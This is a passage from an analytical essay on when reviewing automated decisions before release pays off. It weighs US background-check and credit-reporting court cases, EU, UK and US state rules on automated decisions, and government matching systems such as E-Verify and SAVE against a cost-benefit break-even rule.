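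A poor catch rate can be a reason to spend more on each review. Suppose a company could order the court file for every negative report, raising the cost per review from $5 to $15 and the catch rate from 60 to 90 percent. The net benefit would rise from $25.78 to $31.17 per report. A quick glance that costs $1 and catches 17 percent would lower the net benefit to $7.72, because it would save $4 per report but prevent $22.06 less harm.

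The company has little reason to pay for the better check. If it counts only avoided disputes, raising the catch rate from 60 to 90 percent saves it just 9 cents more per negative report. If a customer or court expects some review and nobody measures the catch rate, the glance is the cheapest way to provide it.

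## What the law requires before release and afterwards

A screening company that counts only its own costs has little reason to pay for a good review, so the law largely determines how much checking applicants get. For consumer reports in the United States, judges and juries decide how much is enough when they apply the FCRA's duty to follow "reasonable procedures". Someone who sues must show that the report was inaccurate and that the agency was at least negligent about accuracy. A negligent agency must pay for any harm the person proves its negligence caused. If the agency acted wilfully, which includes recklessly, a court can add punitive damages, and can award a statutory sum to people who cannot prove a loss.

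Judges who apply this standard weigh harm against cost, much as the break-even rule does, but usually without figures. They have reached opposite results.

### Cases that let the agency wait for a complaint

In August 2002, Monogram Bank of Georgia refused Lloyd Sarver credit because his Experian report listed a bankruptcy, though he had never filed for one. The bankruptcy appeared only on his accounts with Cross Country Bank, one of six lenders in the report, and Sarver argued that someone at Experian should have noticed that this was odd.

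In *Sarver v. Experian Information Solutions*, Evans (2004) rejected this argument for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Experian's compliance manager had described a database of about 200 million names and 2.6 billion entries from some 40,000 sources, with over 50 million updates a day. The company's software compiled a new report whenever a lender asked for one. Evans thought it would be unreasonable to make Experian examine each report for anomalies and investigate any it found, unless it already had notice that a particular lender's data were widely unreliable. He relied on *Henson v. CSC Credit Services*, a 1994 decision that let agencies trust a court's list of judgments until the consumer objects, because background research would raise prices for everyone.

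The size of the database does not by itself determine whether reviews are worth their cost. A larger agency pays for more reviews but also prevents more wrongful refusals, so the number of outputs cancels out of the break-even rule. The rule compares the cost of one review with the harm it prevents on average, and Evans gave no figure for either. He also assumed that Experian would have to examine every entry individually. Software could have picked out the reports in which only one lender's accounts showed a bankruptcy. Staff would have had to read only those reports, some of which would have been correct because people open new accounts after a bankruptcy.

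Later correction did not help Sarver either. He wrote to Experian on August 29, giving only his name and address. Experian asked for his Social Security number and other details, and he sued instead of sending them. Evans found he had no damages to claim under the FCRA's dispute rules. The bank had refused him before Experian knew of the error, and he did not apply for credit between his letter and the following February, when Experian removed the account. Nobody had to compensate him for the original refusal, because the duty of accuracy did not require the check that might have prevented it and the duty to investigate began only with his letter.

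The same court went further in a case about a narrower check. Andrea Childress and her husband had filed for bankruptcy and then asked the bankruptcy court to dismiss the case, which it did in 2006. Experian reported the bankruptcy as "dismissed". Once an agency receives documents certifying that a consumer withdrew a bankruptcy case, the FCRA requires it to report the withdrawal. Childress argued that Experian should find out for itself why each case had ended instead of waiting for documents.

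In *Childress v. Experian Information Solutions*, Posner (2015) considered Childress's proposal, which would have required "a live human being, with at least a little legal training" to read every bankruptcy dismissal. Experian got its bankruptcy results from LexisNexis, which collected them from the courts' online records. A person would be needed because the 94 bankruptcy courts word their entries so differently that LexisNexis had not managed to write software that could reliably tell a voluntary dismissal from an involuntary one. Posner called that too much to ask when the agency could instead act on information from the person concerned.

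Childress is a more serious obstacle to targeted review than Sarver, because the plaintiff wanted a check on only one kind of negative output. But the harm at stake was small. Her report was incomplete but true, since a case that the petitioner withdraws is also dismissed. A lender would also learn little from the extra detail, as Posner pointed out, because some people withdraw a case only when they expect the court to refuse to cancel their debts. Suppose half of all dismissals are voluntary and a reader can identify every one. Suppose also that omitting the distinction changes a lender's decision in 2 percent of those cases, and costs the borrower $500 each time. Reading a dismissal is then worth $5 on average. A trained reader probably costs more than that per dismissal, even though half of the entries lack the detail that Childress wanted.

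Posner's preferred alternative had not worked well for Childress. Her lawyer asked Experian in 2009 to remove the bankruptcy because she had ended it voluntarily, and Experian refused. When she wrote again in 2012, Experian deleted the entry, but only because it was about to reach seven years old, the age at which the company removes bankruptcies anyway. Posner did not decide whether her letter counted as the documentation that the Act requires. He also ruled against her because he considered the report accurate and because she had not shown that her proposed procedure was reasonable, so the case doesn't establish that human review of a category of records is always too expensive.

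### Cases that expected a check first

In February 1996, Deborah Wilson applied for a flat at Parkview Apartments in Minnesota. For $15, the landlord could get an "Instant Inquiry" report from Rental Research Services, which screened tenants for the owners of more than 200,000 homes in the state. For another $14, it could get a version limited to information that Rental Research had confirmed. Wilson's Instant Inquiry report listed twelve "possible" eviction cases against women called Deborah or Debra Wilson, and Parkview turned her down. When she complained that ten of the cases were not hers, the company took about a week to send a report without them.

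Above the list, the company had printed a warning that the records matched only by name and needed verification. It argued that the report was accurate because it had copied the housing courts' records correctly and had not claimed that they all belonged to Wilson.

Heaney (1999), in *Deborah Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc*, wrote for two of the three judges on an appeals panel that a jury should decide whether the company had been negligent. The Act requires a report to be accurate about the individual it covers, so faithfully copying a stranger's eviction record is not enough. Heaney thought agencies could escape this duty altogether if a printed warning satisfied it. The list of twelve eviction cases also suggested a mistake, because landlords had filed them all within less than three years, including two on the same day in different counties.

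To weigh the cost of checking, Heaney adopted a balancing test from an earlier case. An agency must do more the more misleading its information is and the more easily it can get something better. The company had said that verification might be impossible or far too expensive, but it already sold a verified report and had corrected Wilson's report within a week. Heaney also doubted that landlords would check the reports themselves. Only one or two percent of flats in the area were vacant, so a landlord could choose an applicant with a clean report. By the time an agency corrected an error, someone else would often have rented the flat.

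James Loken, the dissenting judge, thought the ruling would expose the company to a jury trial whenever a $15 report included someone else's eviction. He expected the company to then stop reporting evictions. Landlords would either search court records at greater expense or accept more tenants who did not pay, and everyone's rent would rise. Loken also thought the landlord was better placed to verify a record, after deciding that it mattered. Wilson's report listed bankruptcies and unpaid debts too, so a landlord might have rejected her without reading the evictions.

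Loken's argument about cost depends on how often such lists are wrong. A rough estimate can take the $14 as the cost of a check and assume that landlords reject 40 percent of applicants with a possible eviction, that the check catches 60 percent of errors, and that each wrongful rejection does $500 of unrepaired harm in lost application fees and extra weeks of searching. Checking then pays for itself if more than about 12 percent of the reports with a possible eviction are wrong. A company that matches common names without a birth date probably has a much higher error rate. However, the landlord pays for a check that benefits the applicant.

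A stricter matching rule would have been cheaper, but it would also have removed accurate records. The housing courts had listed one of Wilson's two real cases under the first name Deborah and the other under Debra, so software that required an exact match would have missed one of them.

In July 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated Heaney's opinion, in an order also called *Deborah Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc* (1999). The Federal Trade Commission supported Wilson at the rehearing, and a credit bureau trade association supported the company, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Deborah Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc* (2000). The ten judges split five to five, so the trial court's dismissal of her complaint stood under the Eighth Circuit's three-sentence ruling, *Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc* (2000). A tie sets no precedent, so other judges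 may follow Heaney's reasoning but are not bound by it.

A jury heard the case of David Alan Smith, who by 2012 had delivered alcoholic drinks in Michigan for ten years. That year, Great Lakes Wine and Spirits bought his employer and made everyone reapply. It offered Smith a job on condition that he passed a background check by LexisNexis. LexisNexis found the Florida fraud convictions of David Oscar Smith, who had the same date of birth but lived in Alabama, and Great Lakes withdrew the offer.

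Smith had given Great Lakes his middle name, but Great Lakes did not pass it on to LexisNexis, whose order form let employers leave the middle name field blank. An executive at LexisNexis's successor testified that the middle name "Alan" would have ruled out the match (Goldsmith, 2014, *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions, Inc*). LexisNexis also had an Equifax credit report on "David A. Smith" before it released the background check, but its policy was not to compare the two.

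The employer did not catch the error either, although its human resources director testified that the Florida convictions had made her doubt the report. She still considered it Smith's job to get the record corrected, and the company did not hire people with fraud convictions. Smith faxed his driving licence to LexisNexis, which cleared the report within about four weeks of the rejection. He went six weeks without pay before starting work and borrowed money from his parents and sister.

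LexisNexis argued in its defence that people disputed only 0.2 percent of the roughly 10 million criminal background reports it sold each year. Goldsmith (2015), in *David Alan Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions Inc*, treated this as one piece of evidence among others for the jury to weigh. The jury had found the company negligent and wilful and awarded Smith $75,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Goldsmith reduced the punitive damages to $150,000.

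On appeal, Rogers (2016) upheld the finding of negligence in *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions*, calling it "a close call". More than 125,000 people in the United States are called David Smith, and a jury could conclude that a careful agency would ask for more than a birth date when checking one of them. The deciding fact was that the form already had a field for the middle name. Rogers gave the Equifax report less weight. Failing to compare the two records might not have been negligent by itself, but it supported the jury's view.

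The dispute rate did help LexisNexis on wilfulness. Rogers called it "remarkably low" and saw it as a sign that the company's procedures generally worked. LexisNexis had also corrected the report soon after Smith complained, and Smith had presented no evidence of similar complaints. The court therefore cancelled the punitive damages.

A low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, especially for people with very common names. If 125,000 David Smiths have birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, each shares his exact birth date with nearly six others. If one in ten has a criminal record in a national database, a David Smith without a record has about a 43 percent chance of a false match on name and birth date. A system that matches people this way could still have an overall dispute rate of 0.2 percent.

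The finding on similar complaints is also open to question. At trial, Smith relied on evidence that over 1,000 people in five years had complained to LexisNexis that their reports included someone else's crimes, and that the company had corrected those reports. LexisNexis replied that it had produced some 24 million reports in that time and might have removed the records for other reasons.

Smith's lost wages came to only $2,640, so most of his $75,000 was for distress and harm to his reputation. An award of that size gives a company some reason to review its reports. In the hiring case, a $5 targeted review paid for itself once each wrong rejection cost the company about $400 in damages and other expenses. Damages alone would average $400 if about one in 190 wrongly rejected applicants won $75,000. With the $150,000 in punitive damages added, one in 560 would be enough. The ruling on wilfulness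 therefore matters a good deal to a company deciding how much to check, even though both courts agreed that LexisNexis had been negligent.

### What separates the two lines of cases

| Case | The error | The check the consumer wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarver | Another man's account, marked as bankrupt | Examine reports for anomalies | Experian won |
| Childress | Missing detail in a true record | Read every bankruptcy dismissal | Experian won |
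| Wilson | Evictions matched by name alone | Verify possible evictions | Dismissal stood after a tied vote |
| Smith | Convictions matched without a middle name | Require the middle name | Smith won on negligence |

Goldsmith explained the difference by where the error arose. An agency may generally rely on a reputable source, such as a bank or a court, until it learns of a problem. But the agency itself decides which records belong to which person, so it must take reasonable care in doing so. In Smith's case, the Florida records were accurate but belonged to someone else.

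This distinction makes economic sense. The agency has to research each case separately to find an error in a court's records, whereas a better matching rule improves every report at once. Consumers are also better able to notice mistakes in their own court records, but as Heaney observed, nobody can anticipate that a stranger's eviction will appear in her report.

But Sarver's case fits the distinction badly. Evans's opinion doesn't establish Goldsmith's claim that the bank was entirely at fault. Evans wrote that the account belonged to another Lloyd Sarver, and that Experian used identifying details from lenders to link accounts to people. The bank may have sent the wrong details, or Experian may have linked the account to the wrong man. If Experian did, the leading case for later correction concerned a false match, the kind of error for which other courts expect more care.

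Warning signs do not clearly distinguish the cases either. Sarver's report showed a bankruptcy at only one lender, Wilson's showed evictions in two counties on one day, and Smith's showed two different middle names. LexisNexis argued that such discrepancies are too common to investigate, partly because credit reports often list several versions of a person's name. Goldsmith found this argument troubling because it would let a company excuse poor procedures by pointing out how many chances for error it had.

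Whether to review reports with a discrepancy depends more on how often discrepancies turn out to be errors than on how common they are. Suppose only one mismatch in 20 reveals a false match, and the other 19 are nicknames or typing mistakes. Reports with a mismatch then have an error rate of 5 percent, and in the hiring case a $5 review was easily worth its cost at that rate.

The cost of the proposed check best explains the results. Childress wanted someone with legal training to read every dismissal, while Smith wanted LexisNexis to stop letting employers leave the middle-name field blank on a form. The company objected that some people have no middle name, but its own witness agreed that the form could ask whether there was one. A consumer's chances therefore depend partly on whether their lawyer can propose an inexpensive check.

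They also depend on who has to prove the cost. Posner left it to Childress to show that her procedure was reasonable. Goldsmith refused to put that burden on Smith, and listed three approaches that other courts had taken. Some require a little evidence of carelessness beyond the error itself, some let a jury infer carelessness from the error, and some make the agency prove that its procedures were reasonable. The agency knows what a review costs and how often its matches are wrong, so a rule that leaves the proof to consumers will defeat some claims even when the missing check would have been worth its cost.

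### Alerts that nobody received

The credit bureau TransUnion used to sell lenders a product that compared their customers with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names. If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report calling the customer a "potential match", although thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

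Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert. A jury found three wilful violations of the FCRA and awarded more than $60 million, or over $7,300 each. Kavanaugh (2021), in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, wrote for the US Supreme Court that only people whom a violation has concretely harmed can sue over it in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 during the period covered by the lawsuit. Those people could sue, because telling others that someone may be a terrorist does much the same harm as defamation. The other 6,332 could not claim damages for the inaccurate alerts, which Kavanaugh compared to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

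TransUnion had argued that "potential match" was technically true, as Rental Research had argued about its "possible" evictions. The Supreme Court did not accept this argument, and neither had Heaney. The Court's ruling supports people in Wilson's position in one respect, since a cautious label does not make a false match harmless.

In another respect, the ruling favours waiting. If the jury's award had covered only the 1,853 people, at the same amount per person, it would have been under $14 million. TransUnion had used the same careless rule on everyone, but for more than three-quarters of them, private lawsuits gave it no reason to fix the rule before a lender asked for a report. Kavanaugh allowed that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk can seek a court order to prevent the harm. But that person must first know that the alert exists.

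The Court also held that only Ramirez himself could sue over the letters that TransUnion sent to people who asked for their files. The group had complained that the company had not given them the complete files that the FCRA requires. Someone who receives an incomplete file may not learn what there is to dispute, so the ruling weakens the incentive to give people the information they need to seek a correction.

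Four of the nine justices disagreed. In the main dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on an older tradition in which violating a person's private legal right was itself an injury, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Under that approach, all 8,185 people could have sued, and an agency would have had to pay for careless matching even if nobody had seen the result.

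### Federal guidance on matching

A few months after the ruling, the CFPB issued an advisory opinion that matching records to people by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the FCRA. In a January 2024 advisory opinion on background checks, the CFPB interpreted the Act as requiring procedures to keep out duplicate entries and records that a court has sealed or expunged, and to include the outcome of a case where one is available.

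In May 2025, the agency withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or overturn any court decision. Consumers can still argue that name-only matching is unreasonable, and the verdict against TransUnion shows that a jury may agree.

The loss of the CFPB's opinion may matter more for wilfulness. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company had not been reckless in following a mistaken but reasonable reading of the FCRA, partly because no appeals court or regulator had given guidance against it. LexisNexis tried to use that ruling against Smith. Goldsmith answered that *Safeco* concerned the meaning of the law, whereas the care a company took is a question of fact. Other judges may not make the same distinction. A company that matches by name alone can now point out that the CFPB has withdrawn its opinion against the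 practice.

### Rules for automated decisions

The FCRA regulates consumer reports, but many automated decisions don't use one. US government agencies must also meet the constitutional test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which does not apply to private companies. Newer laws cover automated decisions more directly, but they differ in how much they require before a decision and how much afterwards.

| Law | Before the decision | After the decision |
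|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Contractual need, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Special conditions only where sensitive data are used | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design that allows human oversight, and trained people to carry it out | An explanation of the system's role |
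| Colorado's AI law as passed in 2024 | Notice and an assessment of the system's risks | Reasons, correction of wrong data and an appeal |
| California's privacy regulations | Notice and usually a right to opt out | An explanation on request, and in some cases an appeal |

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that a company or agency makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only on one of the three grounds in the table. The rule doesn't apply if a person checks each decision before it is made final, provided that the check is more than a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rule by leaving the final refusal to the lender.

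In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for lenders to refuse loans automatically without prior review, though applicants would keep the right to contest a refusal.

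Britain has already moved in that direction. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the 2025 Act replaced it, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three special grounds unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Protection now comes mostly after the decision, so it depends on how many people object and how well the organisation responds. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation should not be able to remove these rights just by having someone sign the decision.

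The EU's AI Act puts more of its requirements before the decision. Its high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the output, resist automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation can meet these duties without having a person check every output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

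In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law that would impose duties on companies both before and after automated decisions. Before using a high-risk system for important decisions, companies would have to assess it and tell people about it. After a decision against someone, the company would have to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before these duties began, and its terms have remained in dispute.

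From January 2027, California's privacy regulator requires companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to give notice first and usually let people opt out. A company can often refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Applicants then lose the chance to opt out beforehand, and the appeal helps only those who file one. The state's privacy act largely exempts data that the FCRA already regulates, so most background checks remain subject to the older federal rules.

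The California regulations also define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A doctor who approves refusals in batches without opening the patients' files would not meet that definition.

The AI Act does require people to check individual outputs when a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule covers only matches, so most people scanned by a camera never need a review. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of false matches and they err independently, together they catch 84 percent. In the hiring case, a second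 $5 review of that kind would add $12.31 to the value of checking each negative report. But two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake, which makes the second review worth less.

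## Checking only the outputs that can hurt someone

The EU rule on biometric matches is one of many designs between full review and correction alone. Such designs can be affordable even in very large systems, because the break-even rule for targeted review does not depend on the share of outputs that are negative. An operator can use them only if it can recognise a negative output before releasing it, and if the outputs it releases without review do not contain errors that also do harm.

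The designs differ in who checks the output and in what happens if they don't. A benefit agency that has to verify a match cannot act until it has done so, while an employer that only has to send a warning can act once the recipient fails to reply.

### Verifying a match before cutting a benefit

In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared the federal payroll with welfare records to find government employees who were drawing benefits improperly. In a report for Congress, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, Ortiz (2022) describes this as one of the first well-known matches of its kind. Such a comparison lists people whose records seem to conflict, which can mean fraud but can also come from an outdated file or a shared name.

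Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, before an agency suspends, reduces, ends or finally denies a benefit because of a computer match, it must verify the information independently, tell the person what it found, and allow time to contest it. A match may compare millions of records, but the agency has to verify only the ones it wants to act on.

The 1988 text listed three facts to verify where they applied: the amount of income or property, whether the person could actually use it, and when the person had it. A large bank balance, for example, may belong to an elderly parent whose account the claimant helps to manage. Australia's Robodebt scheme got the timing wrong because it used annual tax records, which showed how much people had earned but not in which fortnight.

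State unemployment offices still follow this rule when they look up claimants in a national directory of newly hired workers. Their agreement with the federal government requires them to treat a directory entry as inconclusive and confirm it before stopping anyone's payments.

Congress loosened the Act in 1990 by letting each participating agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of the agency's own officials, waive verification on two conditions. The information must be limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefit that another agency pays, and the board must have a "high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. These conditions are reasonable for payment amounts, because the paying agency knows what it paid, but they give less protection against a false match, in which an accurate payment record belongs to someone else.

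The 1990 amendment also lets benefit programmes use shorter notice periods set by their own rules, instead of the 30 days the original Act gave everyone to respond. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Amendments of 1990* (1991), the reason was that agencies had to keep overpaying some people while they waited.

Whether a notice period is worth that cost depends on how many people it saves from a wrong decision. Let t be the share of wrongly matched people who object successfully in time, and g the cost of paying a correctly matched person during the wait. If the agency would otherwise act on every match, and the cost of sending letters is negligible, notice pays when

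e·t·L > (1 − e)·g.

Suppose 20 percent of matches are wrong, half of the people affected object in time, and the benefit is $400 a month. A 30-day notice costs an average of $320 per match in extra payments, so it is worthwhile if a wrong cut does more than $3,200 of harm that a later correction would not undo. A 10-day notice costs about $107 per match, but fewer people will find their papers and reply in time. If the agency can recover overpayments later, g is smaller and a long notice is easier to justify.

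Notice adds less when matches have already been verified. If verification removes 60 percent of the wrong matches, only about 9 percent of the people who then receive a notice are wrongly matched, and the harm has to exceed $8,000 before 30 days' notice pays for itself. However, the two safeguards catch different errors. An official can phone an employer to confirm a wage, but the claimant may be the only one who knows that it belongs to a cousin with the same name.

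Agencies were reluctant to accept these duties. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) found that by June 1990 more than half of the states had introduced the notice and verification rules in three welfare programmes, and that those states thought the rules costly and hoped Congress would change them. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found no evidence that the boards used the Act's privacy requirements when deciding whether to approve a match. Two decades later, officials at several agencies told GAO that the Act's demands and short time limits discouraged them from matching. Abandoning those matches was a loss if they would have found more in improper payments than they cost, but a requirement to verify should also discourage matches that produce mostly false leads.

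The Act also has wide gaps. It covers benefit programmes and federal personnel records, but exempts matches for tax administration, some criminal investigations and certain anti-fraud work by inspectors general. It does not cover a company that compares two private databases.

### Warning a worker before the job is lost

E-Verify is a federal system that employers use to check whether new employees may work in the United States. It compares their details with Social Security and immigration records. According to Westat, a research firm that evaluated the system for the government, if a noncitizen's details do not match, an official searches other immigration databases. The system issues a *tentative nonconfirmation*, or flag, only if that search also fails.

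The employer must then tell the worker in writing. According to testimony published by the House Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats, the worker has eight business days to contest the flag with the relevant federal agency, often in person. If nobody resolves it, the system issues a final nonconfirmation, and the worker normally loses the job. The written notice gives the person most likely to spot an error a chance to object in time, as does the notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act before an employer acts on a background report.

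Employers ran about 43.5 million E-Verify checks in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Newswav's *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility?*, and the system cleared 98.3 percent of them automatically. A factsheet from NumbersUSA (2023), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, gives matching figures for the remaining checks, with data updated in July 2025. The counts below apply all these shares to the 43.5 million checks.

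| Outcome | Share of checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared automatically | 98.3% | 42.8 million |
| Flagged, then cleared | 0.17% | 74,000 |
| Flagged and not cleared | 1.51% | 657,000 |

Employers ran another 21.3 million checks in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year. Jenks testified to a House committee that 97.8 percent were cleared almost at once and 0.19 percent, or about 40,000 people, were cleared later.

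About one flag in ten therefore ends with the worker cleared. The other nine were not all correct, because the 657,000 include both unauthorised workers, whom the system is meant to find, and authorised workers who never heard of the flag or did not manage to contest it.

Westat tried to separate these groups. *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (American Immigration Council, 2012) reports Westat's estimate that the system wrongly flagged about 0.8 percent of authorised workers. About 0.3 percent of authorised workers got the error fixed and kept their jobs, while 0.5 percent received a wrong final refusal. About 38 percent of those wrongly flagged therefore had the error corrected, even though the errors came to light before the final decision and the workers had a job to lose.

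Many of them had no chance to object. In the 2009 fiscal year, workers could learn of a flag only from their employer. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) quotes Westat's estimate that 94 percent of final refusals that year were accurate. Westat estimated that the figure would have been 99 percent if every authorised worker had known about the flag and how to contest it. On that estimate, proper notice would have prevented about five in six of the wrong refusals.

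Employers have little reason to deliver such a warning carefully. They have to keep the worker on while the case is open, and some would rather hire someone else. Testimony published by AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, cites an earlier finding that 9 percent of long-term users of the system did not notify workers of a flag or did not do so in writing. Other employers broke the rules by penalising workers who were still contesting a flag.

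The Department of Homeland Security has since added safeguards against missing notices, so the old estimate of a wrongly flagged worker's chance of correction may no longer hold. If it did, the 74,000 workers cleared in 2024 would imply about 123,000 others whom the system wrongly refused. A careful count would require tracing a sample of unresolved cases, including those of workers who left without contesting the flag.

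Even a timely objection can fail. E-Verify's *Alert* told employers that a technical fault had affected cases referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers may have received a final refusal even after going to a Social Security office to resolve the mismatch. To fix this, the employer had to open a new case, so workers again depended on an employer that might already have dismissed them.

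### Citizenship checks of voter rolls

The same department runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Agencies long used it to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits one person at a time. In 2025 the department linked SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the new version works.

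A state submits each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. If Social Security's file shows that the voter is a citizen, the check ends. If the file suggests that the voter is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, the system searches other federal databases, and someone reviews the responses by hand. If no immigration number is available, the automated search stops and the system requests more information. State election offices rarely have that number, so they have to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

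The manual check is therefore least available in the cases where the data are least reliable. People don't have to tell Social Security that they have become citizens until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so someone who got a card as an immigrant and later naturalised can be listed as a noncitizen for decades. Internal documents show that the department knew these records could produce false results.

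By September 2026, the citizenship-check system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,270, according to government figures in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Texas checked 18 million voters, flagged 2,724 and later reinstated about 20 percent of them as citizens. If the same share of all flags were wrong, the system would have wrongly flagged only about one voter in 11,000, but a flag would still be a poor basis for removing anyone from the voter rolls.

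The true share in Texas may be higher, because counties removed flagged voters who did not reply within 30 days to a letter asking for proof of citizenship. A citizen who missed the letter would still be among the roughly 2,180 voters the state has not reinstated. Texas referred 117 of the flagged cases to investigators for possible illegal voting.

NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager and had voted for almost ten years. He held a US passport, so another federal department already had proof of his citizenship. He received the letter in November 2025, and the county cancelled his registration.

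A quick check of local records would have prevented some of these letters. In Travis County, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Boone County, Missouri, the clerk opened the file of the second person on her list and found the initials of a colleague who had registered him at his naturalisation ceremony. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026) reports that more than half of the 74 people flagged there turned out to be citizens. Missouri had told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone confirmed the results.

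Timing matters because a state can restore a registration but not a missed vote. Texas lets people back on the roll as soon as they show proof, so the recoverable share is high for most of the year, but for any given election it drops to zero once the polls close. Federal law reflects this by banning systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election. In June 2026 the district court struck down the expanded system under privacy and social security law, without deciding the Computer Matching Act claims. In September the Supreme Court let the government use the system again while the case continues, partly because federal law still allows inquiries about individual voters during those 90 days.

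Several states then had to decide what to do about people who did not answer. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) describes what happened to voters in the weeks before the November election.

| State | Voters contacted | Effect while citizenship is unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Over 5,000 | A ballot for federal offices only |
| Alaska | Over 3,000 | Inactive status and a ballot that counts only after a check |
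| North Carolina | Nearly 1,400 | All citizens may still vote |

Fewer than 2,000 people in Utah replied. Many of those contacted were older voters who had not needed documents when they registered, so not replying was weak evidence that someone was not a citizen. North Carolina's rule avoids most of the harm to people who don't reply, but the state sent its letters two days before early voting began, and they may have led some recipients to think they could not vote.

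The Justice Department argues that every illegal ballot cancels out a citizen's vote, which would make it harmful to leave a noncitizen on the roll. Checking each flag against better evidence also helps prevent illegal voting, since it directs investigators to the people most likely to be noncitizens. Before the same election, the department compiled its own lists from state records and federal databases. Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026) reports an analysis of the department's California list of 20,930 people, which found that 42 percent of the names examined did not appear in the state's current voter files. In reviews of earlier lists, Nevada found no noncitizen voters among 1,500 suspects, and a county in Arizona reduced 207 possible cases to eight.

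### Looking only at the flagged photographs

Cameras in the Australian state of Queensland photograph drivers to detect phone use and unfastened seatbelts. Software discards the images that show no likely offence, and people look at the rest before the state fines anyone. According to the Queensland Audit Office, which examined the programme in 2025, the software assessed about 208 million images in 2024. About 137,000 possible offences reached staff at the state's revenue office, who issued about 114,000 fines.

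Having a person review all 208 million images would have cost about A$11.6 million, assuming five seconds per image and a labour cost of A$40 an hour. At the same hourly rate, spending a full minute on each of the 137,000 possible offences would have cost about A$91,000 and allowed a much closer look.

In the last stage, reviewers rejected about one case in six. Some of those may have been real offences in blurred photographs, so this is not the software's error rate, but it does show that the reviewers didn't automatically approve every case. The task suits them because they have the evidence in front of them. But so did the officers in Baltimore who approved a speeding ticket for a stationary car. Reviewers who see an offence in five out of six photographs may also get into the habit of approving them.

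Checking photographs of seatbelt offences cannot reveal mistakes made after the photographs are taken. In 2023 Queensland disclosed that it had wrongly applied double demerit points to nearly 2,000 drivers for seatbelt offences, and some of them had lost their licences. The system had counted repeat offences incorrectly. A reviewer could correctly identify every unfastened belt without noticing this error, so the state needed a separate check on penalties severe enough to suspend a licence.

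### Checking approvals that nobody will appeal

Mistakes in a claimant's favour need a different kind of review because complaints are very unlikely to correct them. If the Social Security Administration wrongly refuses disability benefits, the claimant can appeal. But a claimant who is wrongly granted benefits has no reason to complain, and the error may cost the programme money for decades.

State agencies make the initial decisions on Social Security disability claims. The Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the decisions that grant benefits to adults before payment begins, and to select, as far as feasible, those most likely to be wrong. The agency ranks the decisions with a statistical model built from the results of earlier reviews. Federal examiners then check the evidence and send faulty cases back to the state.

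The same break-even rule applies to allowances if H includes the cost to the public, even though an allowance is not a negative output, since nothing in it counts against the claimant. The agency has reported to Congress that these reviews save about ten dollars in future benefits for each dollar they cost. Reviewing a case before payment also spares claimants from repaying money they have already spent.

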